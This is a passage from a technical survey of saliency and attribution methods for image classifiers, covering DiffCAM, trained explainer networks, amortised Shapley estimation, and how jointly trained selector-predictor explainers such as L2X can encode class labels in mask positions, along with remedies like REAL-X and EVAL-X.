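*DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines feature maps as CAM does, but chooses the weights by comparing the image with a group of reference images. The paper illustrates this with a model that predicts whether students pass a language test from their reading and writing scores, with writing having the larger effect on the prediction. One student who fails writes as well as the average student who passes but reads poorly. A gradient would highlight writing, while DiffCAM highlights reading because that is where this student differs from those who pass.

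The method starts by averaging each feature map, which gives the image a list of features $z$. Let $\hat\mu$ be the mean of the same features over the reference group, and let the matrix $S_v$ describe how much the references vary around that mean. DiffCAM looks for the direction in which the image stands furthest from the group, relative to the variation within it:

$$w^* = \arg\max_w \frac{\big(w^\top (z - \hat\mu)\big)^2}{w^\top S_v\, w} = S_v^{-1}(z - \hat\mu), \qquad H = \sum_k w^*_k A^k$$

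Multiplying $w^*$ by a constant gives an equally good direction, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter. If there are fewer reference images than features, $S_v$ has no inverse. Li and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal to keep the calculation stable.

DiffCAM's formula doesn't include a class score or probability. Suppose a network has one feature for snow and one for bears, and a photograph has the values (3, 2). If the reference group has a mean of (1, 1) and $S_v$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the weights are 2/4 = 0.5 for snow and 1/1 = 1 for bears. The bear feature gets more weight, although it differs less from the mean, because it varies less among the references. If the classifier's "polar bear" score is five times the snow feature, CAM's weights are (5, 0), while DiffCAM's are still (0.5, 1). With equally snowy references whose mean is (3, 1) and the same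 $S_v$, DiffCAM's weights become (0, 1), and the heatmap shows only the feature that the classifier ignores.

A DiffCAM heatmap therefore describes the network's features and the reference data, but not the decision. One advantage is that the method also works on networks that have learned features from unlabelled images and have no classes to explain. According to Li and colleagues, the choice of reference group determines what the heatmap explains. Comparing the picture with images from all other classes shows what sets it apart in general, while comparing it with images from one class shows why it does not belong to that class. For instance, when they compared a handwritten nine with zeros, the map highlighted the bottom of the nine. For ImageNet they recommend a group of similar classes, and they used the 100 class averages closest to the image.

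DiffCAM was competitive with other methods in a test that removed the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It matched object boxes about as well as LayerCAM, another CAM variant. The clearest improvement was on chest X-rays, where the maps had to locate signs of pneumonia that doctors had marked. DiffCAM's precision, averaged over levels of recall, was 0.492, compared with 0.467 for Grad-CAM. These scores don't show that the classifier used those signs, because comparing a patient with other patients may well be a good way to find an abnormality whether or not the classifier used it.

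Li and colleagues also compared handwritten zeros that a classifier had mislabelled, mostly as sixes, with the zeros in the training set. The maps highlighted breaks in the loop and stray strokes, which the researchers suspect caused the errors. The maps alone can't confirm this, because they would look the same if the classifier had labelled those digits correctly. Closing a break in the loop and running the classifier again would be a direct test.

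## Training a network to draw the heatmaps

Fong and Vedaldi's search for a mask takes 300 steps and starts from scratch for every picture. An explainer network is optimised once, during training, and then draws each heatmap in a single forward pass. Most of these methods don't run the target model when drawing the heatmap, so the result is faithful only if the explainer learned that model's behaviour correctly.

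### The masking network of 2017

Dabkowski and Gal start from an objective that a good mask $M$ should minimise for an image $X$ and a class $c$:

$$L(M) = \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(M) + \lambda_2 \mathrm{AV}(M) - \log f_c\big(\Phi(X, M)\big) + \lambda_3\, f_c\big(\Phi(X, 1-M)\big)^{\lambda_4}$$

As before, $f_c$ is the class probability, and $\Phi(X, M) = X \odot M + R \odot (1-M)$ replaces the masked-out parts of the image with a reference image $R$. TV is a total-variation penalty like Fong and Vedaldi's, but with squared differences, and AV is the average mask value, which favours small masks. The logarithmic term favours masks that keep enough of the image for the target model to recognise the class. The final term favours masks for which the class probability is low once the kept region is removed. The objective therefore combines the preservation and deletion games, which Fong and Vedaldi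 optimised separately.

The exponent $\lambda_4$, which Dabkowski and Gal set to 0.3, ensures that removing leftover evidence still lowers the loss noticeably when the probability is already small. If removing the region has lowered the probability to 0.01, a further drop to 0.001 changes the probability itself by only 0.009, but with the exponent the value falls from 0.25 to 0.13.

The earlier four-pixel picture, with a classifier that uses only snow, shows how the objective works. The probability of "polar bear" was 0.9 with both snow pixels, 0.8 with one and 0.1 with neither. With $\lambda_3 = 5$, the value Dabkowski and Gal used, the two terms that involve the target model are:

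| Pixels the mask keeps | Term for the kept region | Term for the rest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear only | 2.3 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| One snow pixel | 0.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Both snow pixels | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Whole picture | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Keeping only the bear scores as badly as keeping nothing. Keeping a single snow pixel is enough for the preservation game, but it scores poorly here because reversing the mask leaves the other snow pixel. The size term then makes keeping just the two snow pixels score better than keeping the whole picture.

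Dabkowski and Gal trained a network, the explainer, to output $M$, rather than minimising the objective separately for each image. Training minimised the objective over 250,000 ImageNet photographs. In each step, the explainer outputs a mask, the target model runs on the edited photographs, and the gradient passes back through the target model, whose weights stay fixed, to the explainer's weights. They trained a separate explainer for each target model (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50).

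The explainer is a U-Net, a type of network that shrinks an image to coarse feature maps and then enlarges them in stages. At each stage it adds back the finer feature maps of the same size, which helps it draw sharp outlines. The shrinking half, called the encoder, is a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and its weights stay frozen.

The user also tells the explainer which class to look for. Each class $s$ has a learned list of numbers $C_s$, called its embedding, which the network compares with the features $F_{ij}$ at each position of the coarsest feature map:

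$$Y_{ij} = F_{ij}\,\sigma\big(F_{ij}^\top C_s\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a position showing a dog has features (2, 0), one showing a cat has (0, 2), and the embedding for "dog" is (2, −2). The dot products with the embedding are 4 and −4, which $\sigma$ turns into 0.98 and 0.02. Multiplying each position's features by its value leaves the dog's almost unchanged and reduces the cat's to nearly zero. The enlarging half of the network then refines this rough location into a mask with a quarter of the image's width and height.

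At first, Dabkowski and Gal always asked the explainer for the photograph's true class. It learned to ignore the request and mark the dominant object, since that was nearly always the right answer. They solved this by asking for a fake class 30% of the time and applying only the size term then, so that the best response to a fake request was an empty mask. The trained explainer left the mask empty when they asked for an Irish setter or a street sign in pictures that contained neither.

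With this solution, the loss for a fake request doesn't involve the target model, because the class counts as absent based on the photograph's label. If the target model wrongly detects a street sign, a user would want to know what caused the mistake, but training has pushed the explainer towards a blank map in such cases.

Dabkowski and Gal also used a new reference image for every edit. Half the time it was a strongly blurred copy of the photograph, and otherwise a random colour with added noise. A mask that works only because of how its edges look against one reference image will fail against the next. They report that changing the reference image greatly improved the masks.

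### Why a trained network may resist artefacts

Like Fong and Vedaldi, Dabkowski and Gal found masks that fool the target model. One barely changes the look of a photograph of a tabby cat, but the classifier no longer recognises the cat. Dabkowski and Gal argue that searching for a mask separately for each picture leads to overfitting, because every mask value can be adjusted to suit that picture. Preventing this requires a strong smoothness penalty, which blurs the masks. A trained network has to use the same weights for every picture, so they expect it to learn general patterns more easily than a separate trick for each one, though they accept that it could still learn adversarial masks in theory.

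Some support comes from language models. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to predict, from a target model's internal values, which parts of the input the model could do without. In one test, the target model read a row of digits and decided, for example, whether it contained more 8s than 1s. It was right over 99% of the time, so it must have counted both digits. An exact search for the smallest input that gave the same answer always kept just one digit. The trained predictor, using values from the layer that had taken in the question, marked every 8 and every 1.

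De Cao and colleagues use the term hindsight bias for the search's mistake of treating an input as unused because removing it doesn't change the answer. The model may still have used that input to reach the answer. When they applied their method to a question-answering model one text at a time, without a trained predictor, the misleading results returned.

However, this evidence may not apply to large explainers. De Cao and colleagues' predictor is a small network that receives only what the target model has computed so far, so it has little ability to count the digits itself. A larger explainer may draw better outlines, but it could also count the digits, work out that a single 8 was enough and mark only that one.

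### Learning to rank regions

In April 2026, Schinagl and colleagues published Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), a method that trains an explainer directly on the deletion and insertion scores. The main obstacle is that both scores depend only on the ranking of the pixels. If the explainer gives a snow region the value 0.7 and a bear region 0.6, raising the snow's value to 0.9 doesn't change the ranking. Neither score changes, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent can't improve the explainer.

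AHA replaces the ranking with a soft version, in which a region can partly occupy several places. With $K$ regions, the places have evenly spaced values $p_j$ from 1 down to $1/K$. The method compares each region's value $a_i$ with each place:

$$W_{ij} = \exp\left(\frac{-(a_i - p_j)^2}{\tau}\right)$$

It then rescales the rows and columns of $W$ in turn until each sums to about one. The result gives each region's share of each place in the ranking, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how soft the ranking is. A region's value in the mask for step $k$ is the sum of its shares of the first $k$ places. During training, AHA also adds random noise before rescaling, so that training covers other rankings.

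For the two regions above, the places have values 1 and 0.5. With $\tau = 0.1$ and no noise, the snow occupies 62% of the first place and the bear 38%. If the snow and bear values move apart to 0.9 and 0.4, the shares become 92% and 8%. The first deletion step then removes 92% of the snow instead of 62%. If the class probability falls evenly from 0.9 to 0.1 as the snow fades, it is 0.16 after that step instead of 0.40. The deletion score now improves gradually as the gap widens, so gradient descent has a nonzero gradient to follow.

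Schinagl and colleagues average the heatmap over the squares of a grid and rank the squares, because ranking individual pixels would be slow and would let the explainer exploit fine artefacts. In each training step they choose a random grid size, from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28, and shift the grid by a random amount. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the squares are 32 to 8 pixels wide. A further penalty discourages isolated peaks in the heatmap.

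Varying the grid had a modest effect. The insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.715 with varying grids, and 0.671, 0.698 and 0.710 with fixed grids of 7, 14 and 28 squares per side. Even the finest of these grids is much coarser than single pixels, so the comparison doesn't measure the harm pixel-level tricks would have done.

AHA's explainer gets its features from DINOv3, a large vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. DINOv3's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the class embeddings and the part that turns the features into a heatmap.

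The explainer can also continue training briefly on the image it is explaining. Three of these refinement steps raised the average insertion score for a vision transformer's predicted class from 0.611 to 0.649 and lowered the deletion score from 0.138 to 0.121. Further steps helped less. As with Walker and colleagues' search, these gains are weak evidence of fidelity because the method optimises the scores directly. Refinement is a short per-image search, so it brings back some of the risk of overfitting that Dabkowski and Gal wanted to avoid. The coarse squares and small number of steps limit that risk.

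Barkan, Asher and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Explain*, had already combined training with up to 25 refinement steps per image. Their explainer starts as a copy of the target model's main layers, and they trained it on just 1,000 photographs, one per class. In one example, four steps reduced the share of pixels they had to black out to change the prediction from 20% to 10%. They used two of their evaluation tests to choose the best version of the explainer for each image, so its good results on those tests partly reflect that selection.

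### Predicting Shapley values

An explainer can also learn to output Shapley values. Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained one with an objective based on the same least-squares problem that KernelSHAP solves for each image. Training repeatedly draws an image $X$ and a set $S$ of visible regions, choosing sets in proportion to the KernelSHAP weights, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{X,S}\left[\Big(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(X)\Big)^2\right]$$

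Here $\phi_i(X)$ is the explainer's output for region $i$, and $v(S)$ is again the target model's output with only the regions in $S$ visible. As in KernelSHAP, the values $\phi_i(X)$ must add up to $v$ for the full image minus $v(\emptyset)$. According to *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023), FastSHAP either corrects the explainer's outputs to meet this condition or adds a penalty for violating it.

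The earlier model outputs 1 if regions A and B are both visible and 0 otherwise. If the explainer outputs 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B, the sum is 0.2 too low, so the correction adds 0.1 to each and gives 0.8 and 0.2. The model outputs 0 when only one region is visible, so the squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. With the true Shapley values, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.25, the lowest possible for two values that sum to 1. The explainer can therefore learn Shapley values from the target model's outputs, without any correct Shapley values to train on.

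Covert and colleagues' simpler approach, stochastic amortisation, trains the explainer to predict noisy Shapley estimates. It works if the errors average out, although the noise slows learning. Suppose the true value for a certain kind of region is 0.5, and the estimates are 0.1 for half the images and 0.9 for the other half. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.5, so the explainer learns the true value even though every label is wrong. If every estimate were 0.2 too high, it would learn 0.7, and more data would not help.

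They tested this on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, with images divided into 196 patches. They ran KernelSHAP with a million samples per image to get nearly exact Shapley values for comparison. The explainer's predictions were about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, although its training labels used only about a tenth as many samples. Training on labels from an estimator with a known systematic error gave poor results, as the theory predicts. FastSHAP was about as accurate as stochastic amortisation for the same amount of computation. Predicting LIME's coefficients was harder because their scale varies between images.

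Shapley predictors have an important advantage over explainers that draw masks, because researchers can compute the correct value of each output from the target model. With enough queries, they can therefore measure the predictor's error on any image. A predictor with a low average error could still make large errors on unusual images.

### Features from another classifier

*P-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2025) builds the explainer from a separate classifier. A frozen ResNet-18 turns the photograph into feature maps, and a few small trainable layers combine them into 1,000 heatmaps of 56 by 56 values, one per class. The method needs no access to the target model's internal layers, so the same explainer design works for convolutional networks and vision transformers.

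During training, P-TAME selects the heatmap for the class that the target model predicts, multiplies the photograph by it and runs the target model on the result. The loss is low if the target model still confidently predicts that class. Other terms penalise large and uneven heatmaps. These terms also cover the heatmaps of randomly chosen other classes, which serves a similar purpose to Dabkowski and Gal's fake labels. Because P-TAME uses the predicted class rather than the photograph's label, it can learn to explain the target model's mistakes. But it uses only the preservation game, so its heatmaps can leave out duplicate evidence, and it always fills the masked areas in the same way.

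Ntrougkas and colleagues say that the ResNet-18 only has to supply useful features, while the trainable layers reflect the target model's reasoning. They tried different separate classifiers with ResNet-50 as the target model. When they kept only the half of each picture that the heatmap ranked highest, ResNet-50's confidence fell by an average of 29% with features from ResNet-18, 37% with MobileNetV3, 43% with MnasNet, and 37% with a ResNet-18 trained on only ten classes. The choice of separate classifier clearly affects how well the explanation works, although the heatmaps in their examples mostly agreed on the main regions. Some of the difference is due to resolution, since the MobileNetV3 and MnasNet heatmaps had only 7 by 7 values.

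### Whose evidence does the map show?

An explainer trained on many photographs may learn where objects usually are and mark them whether or not the target model uses them. Dabkowski and Gal's results don't rule this out. Their explainers for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 produced very similar masks, with localisation errors of 36.9% and 36.7%. The two classifiers may rely on similar parts of a picture, but the masks could also be alike because both explainers used the same kind of frozen ResNet-50 encoder. The explainer for AlexNet had the same design but marked larger regions, so the target model does have some influence. Dabkowski and Gal suggest that AlexNet, a weaker classifier, needs more evidence. That would explain the larger regions, but it wouldn't show that the explainers mark the specific evidence each classifier uses.

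AHA's use of DINOv3 strengthens the doubt. AHA's heatmaps follow the outlines of objects closely, which Schinagl and colleagues present as an advantage. But much of the detail finer than 8 pixels probably comes from DINOv3's features, because the smallest squares that the target model responded to during training were 8 pixels wide. The random shifts of the grid provide some finer information.

Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their explainer might have biases of its own. They also trained an explainer from scratch on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images. It still produced clear masks, so a pretrained encoder isn't necessary. This doesn't rule out bias, because an explainer trained from scratch can also learn what objects look like. They judged the masks partly by whether a person could recognise the objects in them, which is a test of plausibility.

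A better reply is that the explainer learns from the target model's responses. In the polar-bear example, marking the bear gives a loss of 7.1 and marking the snow gives 2.6, so an explainer that marked bears would do badly in training. This argument is convincing for evidence that the target model uses often, but weaker for rare evidence. If the target model relied on a watermark in one photograph out of a hundred, missing it might raise the loss by 4.5 on that photograph but by only 0.045 on average. The explainer might never learn to mark the watermark, and a frozen backbone may not have a feature for it. Yet people often hope a heatmap will reveal unusual cues like this.

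The explainer can also take the target model's own activations as input, so that it can't get features from anywhere else. Phang and colleagues did this with a two-layer convolutional explainer. Ten training photographs per class were enough to bring its localisation error to within three percentage points of the best version. Objects therefore seem easy to locate from a classifier's later layers, but the classifier may not have used those objects in its decision.

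Phang and colleagues also trained an explainer against a changing pool of classifiers instead of a single target model. This explainer had a lower localisation error than the one trained for a fixed classifier (33.2% against 36.1%), but they warn that its maps may be inadequate for interpreting any specific classifier. Accurate object boxes are therefore not evidence that a map shows what a particular model uses.

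A common check replaces the target model's weights with random numbers to see whether the heatmaps change. P-TAME and Phang and colleagues' explainer both pass, but the check is weak evidence about trained explainers. Phang and colleagues' explainer takes the target model's activations as input, so random weights change that input, and almost any network would then give a different output. P-TAME's explainer doesn't use the target model's activations. Without retraining, its heatmaps can change only because the randomised model predicts a different class. With retraining, a change shows that the target model's responses affect the explainer, but not that its heatmaps would differ between two working classifiers that use different evidence.

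Schinagl and colleagues report two experiments that address the question more directly. In one, they used an explainer trained for one vision transformer to explain another with a different patch size, on images that both models classified correctly. The insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.650, compared with 0.715 for the explainer trained for that model, so the borrowed explainer kept about nine tenths of the score. Schinagl and colleagues consider this plausible because accurate classifiers tend to rely on similar evidence in objects, but an explainer that only marked objects would give the same result. Maps from Walker and colleagues' per-image search lost 24% of their score in the same exchange. These maps are more specific to one model, either because they are more faithful to it or because they exploit its quirks.

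In the other experiment, they planted a shortcut. They took the vision transformer that AHA's explainer had learned to explain and trained it further on ImageNet, with a small white circle added to every training picture of sunglasses. The modified model then recognised all the sunglasses pictures that contained a circle. On these pictures, the original explainer marked ordinary features of the class and not the circle. Refinement against the modified model shifted the heatmap towards the circle over five steps.

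AHA draws the first heatmap without running the target model, so for the same picture and class it would have been identical for both models and could not have revealed the change. The experiment shows that refinement can correct an outdated explainer, and that anyone who updates a classifier should also retrain its explainer or refine the heatmaps. It does not show whether an explainer trained for the modified model would mark the circle in a single pass.

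A decisive experiment would be to train that missing explainer. Researchers would need two classifiers that do equally well on ordinary photographs, only one of which relies on the circle. They could confirm this by erasing the circles and checking that only that classifier's output changes. They would then train an explainer for each classifier, using the same backbone and photographs, including some with circles in random places.

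If the explainers are faithful, their single-pass heatmaps of new photographs will mark the circle for the classifier that uses it and not for the other. If both explainers mark the sunglasses and not the circle, they are relying on what they have learned about objects. If both mark the circle, they have learned what tends to appear with the class, regardless of whether the classifier uses it. Repeating the experiment with a different backbone would show how much the heatmaps depend on the explainer's design, and adding the circle to fewer training photographs would show how rare a cue can be before an explainer misses it.

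## How a trained explainer can hide the answer in its mask

The explainers in the previous section learned from a target model with fixed weights, which had been trained on complete pictures and may therefore give unreliable output for masked ones. L2X and INVASE avoid this problem by training a new classifier on the masked pictures, together with the network that chooses the masks. But joint training can lead the two networks to encode the class in the position of a revealed pixel. The predictions are then accurate even though the revealed pixels contain no evidence for them.

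### A selector and a predictor

Both methods train two networks. The selector receives the whole image $X$ and chooses a set $S$ of pixels to reveal. The predictor receives only those pixels, $X_S$, with a fixed value in place of the others, and outputs class probabilities. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, give a general objective for such methods. In its simplest form, training maximises

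$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid X_S) - \lambda |S|\big]$$

where $q(y \mid X_S)$ is the probability the predictor gives to the correct class $y$, $|S|$ is the number of revealed pixels and $\lambda$ is the price of each one.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced L2X in *Learning to Explain: An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Model Interpretation*. It trains a selector to find the pixels that most reduce uncertainty about the class. The user fixes the number of pixels to reveal, $k$, instead of penalising each revealed pixel. A pixel is either chosen or not, which gives gradient descent no useful gradient, so L2X trains with a soft choice. It adds random noise to the selector's scores and applies a softmax, which puts nearly all the weight on one pixel. It does this $k$ times, keeps each pixel's largest weight and multiplies the image by these weights.

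INVASE, by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), can reveal a different number of pixels in each image. Its selector gives each pixel a probability of being visible, and training draws masks from these probabilities. A technique from reinforcement learning then makes a mask more likely if it led to a good prediction compared with that of a third network, which receives the whole image.

L2X's first results on images were encouraging. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, then used L2X to select 4 of the 49 patches in each image. Given only those patches, the classifier gave the same answer as it did for the full image in 95.8% of cases. It had not been trained with the selector, so it could not have learned to infer the answer from which patches were selected.

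### A code made of pixel positions

Suppose the task is to recognise the digits 0 to 9. Number the first ten pixels of the top row from 0 to 9, and assume that they are black in every image. Hidden pixels get a marker value that no real pixel has. When the image shows digit $k$, the selector reveals pixel $k$:

| Digit in the image | Revealed pixel | Its value | Predictor's output |
|---|---|---|---|
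| 0 | 0 | black | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | black | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | black | 8 |

The predictor can ignore the pixel's value, which is always the same, and look up the digit from the pixel's position. The selector, which received the whole image, has already classified the digit, but the heatmap shows only one black pixel in a corner.

The training objective gives this code a higher score than an honest explanation. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 and revealing 40 pixels of the pen stroke is enough to identify the digit with certainty. Both solutions predict perfectly, so the logarithm is 0 for each. The honest explanation scores −0.40 because it reveals 40 pixels, while the code scores −0.01 because it reveals only one.

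Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that the best solution reveals at most one feature per image if the image fully determines the class, there are no more classes than features, and the penalty grows with every extra feature revealed. With $D$ features, there are $D$ ways to reveal exactly one, so each class can have its own position. The selector can infer the class from the image and reveal the feature at that class's position. The predictor can then match the position to the class, so the predictions are perfect. Revealing more features can't improve the predictions and increases the penalty.

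A code can also express uncertainty. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, and there are 307,721 ways to reveal at most two of them. Each could stand for a different set of class probabilities, such as a 70% chance of "3" and a 30% chance of "8".

The lemma describes the best possible solution, which training may not find. On handwritten digits, INVASE revealed much the same pixels regardless of the digit, which Jethani and colleagues attributed to poor optimisation.

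### Features that only decide which rule applies

A selector can also leave out one important feature while revealing others. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, built a set of pictures in which this is easy to see. Each picture has a coloured patch and two photographs, one above the other, each showing a cat or a dog. The label is the animal in the upper photograph if the patch is blue, and the animal in the lower one if it is red.

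A complete explanation would reveal the coloured patch and the photograph it points to. But the selector can use the colour to choose the right photograph and reveal only that. The predictor can then name the animal without the colour, so revealing the patch would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution omits features like the colour, which determine which rule applies, whenever each rule uses a different set of the other features. In their medical example, a blood test for heart injury may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk of death. The explanation would show the scan or the X-ray but not the blood test.

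This failure is harder to notice than a black pixel in a corner, because the revealed photograph is real evidence and the heatmap looks sensible.

Jethani and colleagues measured the problem on three synthetic datasets with eleven random numbers per example. The sign of the eleventh number decided which of the others determined the label, so it mattered in every example. L2X selected it in 24%, 31% and 62% of examples on the three datasets, and INVASE in 41%, 47% and 38%. In theory, neither method would ever select it, but training was imperfect, and L2X sometimes had room for more features than it needed.

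Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, repeated this kind of test and found that L2X selected the eleventh number about 58% of the time and INVASE about 51%. They explain that a rate near one half is expected because both methods replace hidden features with zero. The selector can reveal the eleventh number when it is negative and hide it when it is positive, and the predictor can then treat a zero as "positive" with no loss of accuracy. INVASE found 83% to 90% of the relevant features on these datasets, and would have found more than 99% if it had always selected the eleventh number.

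### Training on random masks

Jethani and colleagues' remedy is to keep the predictor from learning the selector's habits. They train it on masks that keep or hide each pixel by the toss of a coin:

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{X,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid X_r)\big], \qquad r_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(0.5)$$

A random mask does not depend on the image, so the positions of the visible pixels give no information about the class. The predictor can improve only by using the pixels' values. If training succeeds, the predictor outputs the true probability of each class given those values.

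EVAL-X and REAL-X both use a predictor trained on random masks. EVAL-X evaluates the selections of any explainer. REAL-X is an explainer whose selector trains against this predictor instead of one that adapts to the selector.

In the digit example, black pixel 3 alone gives a random-mask predictor no information about the digit. If all digits are equally common, the predictor assigns each a probability of 0.1. The code's score therefore falls from −0.01 to $\ln 0.1 - 0.01 = -2.31$, below the honest 40-pixel explanation's unchanged score of −0.40. REAL-X also selected the eleventh number every time in the synthetic tests, both in the original study and in Ellinson and colleagues' repetition.

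An evaluator has to train on masks that do not come from the explainer, because a classifier retrained on the explainer's own masks could learn how they encode the answer and give them a high score.

### Digits and chest X-rays

On MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, Jethani and colleagues compared the accuracy of each method's own predictor with that of EVAL-X on the same selections. They included BASE-X, a version of REAL-X that trains the selector and predictor jointly. For each method, they chose the setting that revealed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within five percentage points of the 97.8% achieved by a classifier that saw whole images.

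| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image, but EVAL-X did little better than guessing among ten digits from the same pixel. BASE-X is the most useful comparison because it shares REAL-X's optimisation method but trains its predictor differently. Its accuracy dropped by 36 points, against 7 for REAL-X, which suggests that joint training is the cause.

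REAL-X has an advantage in this test because its selector trains against a predictor with the same objective as the evaluator. EVAL-X's accuracy on very sparse masks is an extrapolation. The coin tosses that set its training masks leave an average of 392 of the 784 pixels visible, with a standard deviation of 14, so it practically never trains on a mask that reveals 40 pixels, let alone one. This hardly matters for L2X, because no single pixel could identify ten digits with 96% accuracy, but it makes the results in the middle of the table less certain.

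Jethani and colleagues checked the evaluator directly on the synthetic data by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets of its eleven features. EVAL-X's scores were too low by less than 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and REAL-X came first under both measures on all three datasets. This check isn't possible for images with 784 pixels, because they have far too many subsets.

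The second image experiment used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them showing an enlarged heart. A classifier that saw the whole X-ray was right 78.0% of the time. L2X's own predictor scored 75.0% and BASE-X's scored 74.3%, but EVAL-X scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, with 54.0% on L2X's selections, 51.7% on BASE-X's and 52.3% on INVASE's. EVAL-X scored highest on REAL-X's selections.

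Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether the selected regions held enough information for the diagnosis. They saw the selections in random order and could give ties. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. REAL-X tended to mark the edges of the heart, which doctors use to judge its size.

Human judgement normally tests plausibility, but it carries more weight here. The networks were trained on the diagnoses in the dataset, so the question was where an X-ray shows an enlarged heart, which radiologists know.

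### What random masks leave open

Puli and colleagues define encoding in a way that covers both failures. An explanation encodes if knowing that the selector chose these pixels says more about the label than the pixels' values do:

$$P(y \mid X_S) \neq P(y \mid X_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S)$$

One of their examples has three coin tosses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1. The label copies $a$ if $c$ is 1 and $b$ if $c$ is 0, with a 10% chance of error. Suppose the selector reveals only the toss that the label copies. If it reveals $a = 1$, that value alone implies a 0.7 probability that the label is 1, since the label copies $a$ only half the time. But the selection of $a$ also shows that $c$ is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

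A perfect EVAL-X would use 0.7, and so it penalises this selection. The penalty isn't always large enough, as the average log-probabilities show:

| What the selector reveals | Encodes? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the toss that the label copies | no | −0.33 |
| Only the toss that the label copies | yes | −0.44 |
| Always $a$ | no | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | no | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that the highest possible score always belongs to an explanation that doesn't encode. But when explanations are limited to one feature, that explanation isn't allowed, and the best one that is allowed encodes. A penalty for each revealed feature can have the same effect. Revealing $c$ improves the score by 0.12, so REAL-X would leave it out if the penalty were any higher than that. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch on the cat and dog pictures, it omitted the coloured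 patch in every image.

Their measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a large penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. It ranked the encoding explanations in their tests below the others. But estimating the penalty requires another trained model, and an error in that model can give a good explanation a bad score.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, seek a guarantee against leakage rather than a score. They also count a selection as leaking if it reveals the values of hidden features, and they say that REAL-X helps but does not solve the underlying problem. They prove that nothing leaks only if the probability of a selection depends on the selected values alone. Their method, SUWR, starts with every feature hidden. At each step it uses the visible features to decide whether to stop or what to reveal next, and it never hides a feature again.

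This is a strict condition for a heatmap. SUWR has to take the same first step for every photograph, because it has not yet revealed any of the image. To find a bird that could be anywhere, it might have to reveal several patches of empty sky, which would stay in the explanation. A selector that used the whole photograph and marked only the bird would leak information, because its choice suggests that there is no bird elsewhere, though many people would still find its heatmap useful.

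Ellinson and colleagues return to joint training but fill hidden features with random values from the data, so a predictor has no blanks to recognise. They object that REAL-X's predictor must handle every possible subset of features, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features. Their method found the eleventh number in nearly every case, even when the features were strongly correlated. Photographs are a harder test because the method draws each feature separately, so replaced pixels would look like speckle beside their smooth surroundings and a predictor could learn to detect them.

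Their claim that leakage would be impossible with an all-or-nothing mask and replacements drawn to fit the remaining features seems too strong. Suppose classes A and B are equally common, and one pixel is black or white at random, regardless of class. The selector keeps the pixel if it is white in an A image or black in a B image, and otherwise it is replaced with black or white at random. The pixel ends up white in three quarters of the A images and one quarter of the B images. A predictor trained jointly with the selector could then be right 75% of the time from this pixel alone, although its original colour is unrelated to the class. REAL-X's predictor would not rely on it, because under random masks the pixel's colour does not help predict the class.

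### Explaining a model or explaining the data

Whether these methods explain a classifier or a dataset depends on where $y$ comes from. Chen and colleagues trained L2X on the outputs of an existing classifier to explain that classifier. In the digit and X-ray experiments, $y$ was the dataset label, so the selections show where the images contain information about the label. Puli and colleagues note that the literature often blends the two aims. REAL-X can be used for either, depending on which $y$ it trains on.

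Even when $y$ is the classifier's output, a good selection may not show what the classifier uses. A random-mask predictor estimates the probable output from the visible pixels, so it shares a weakness with the generator that paints snow around a polar bear. If the classifier detects snow, the predictor can infer its output from the bear's face, and neither REAL-X nor EVAL-X would penalise a selection that marked only the face. Training against the snow detector itself would penalise that selection.

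## Computing cost compared

A class saliency map takes one forward and one backward pass through the target model, while RISE can take 8,000 forward passes. A trained explainer needs no passes through the target model when it produces a heatmap, but its training takes hours on several GPUs. The method that needs the least computation therefore depends on how many heatmaps someone needs and what access they have to the target model.

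### Passes per heatmap

| Method | Passes through the target model | Rough equivalent in forward passes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class saliency map | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | 50 forward, 50 backward | 150 | Gradients |
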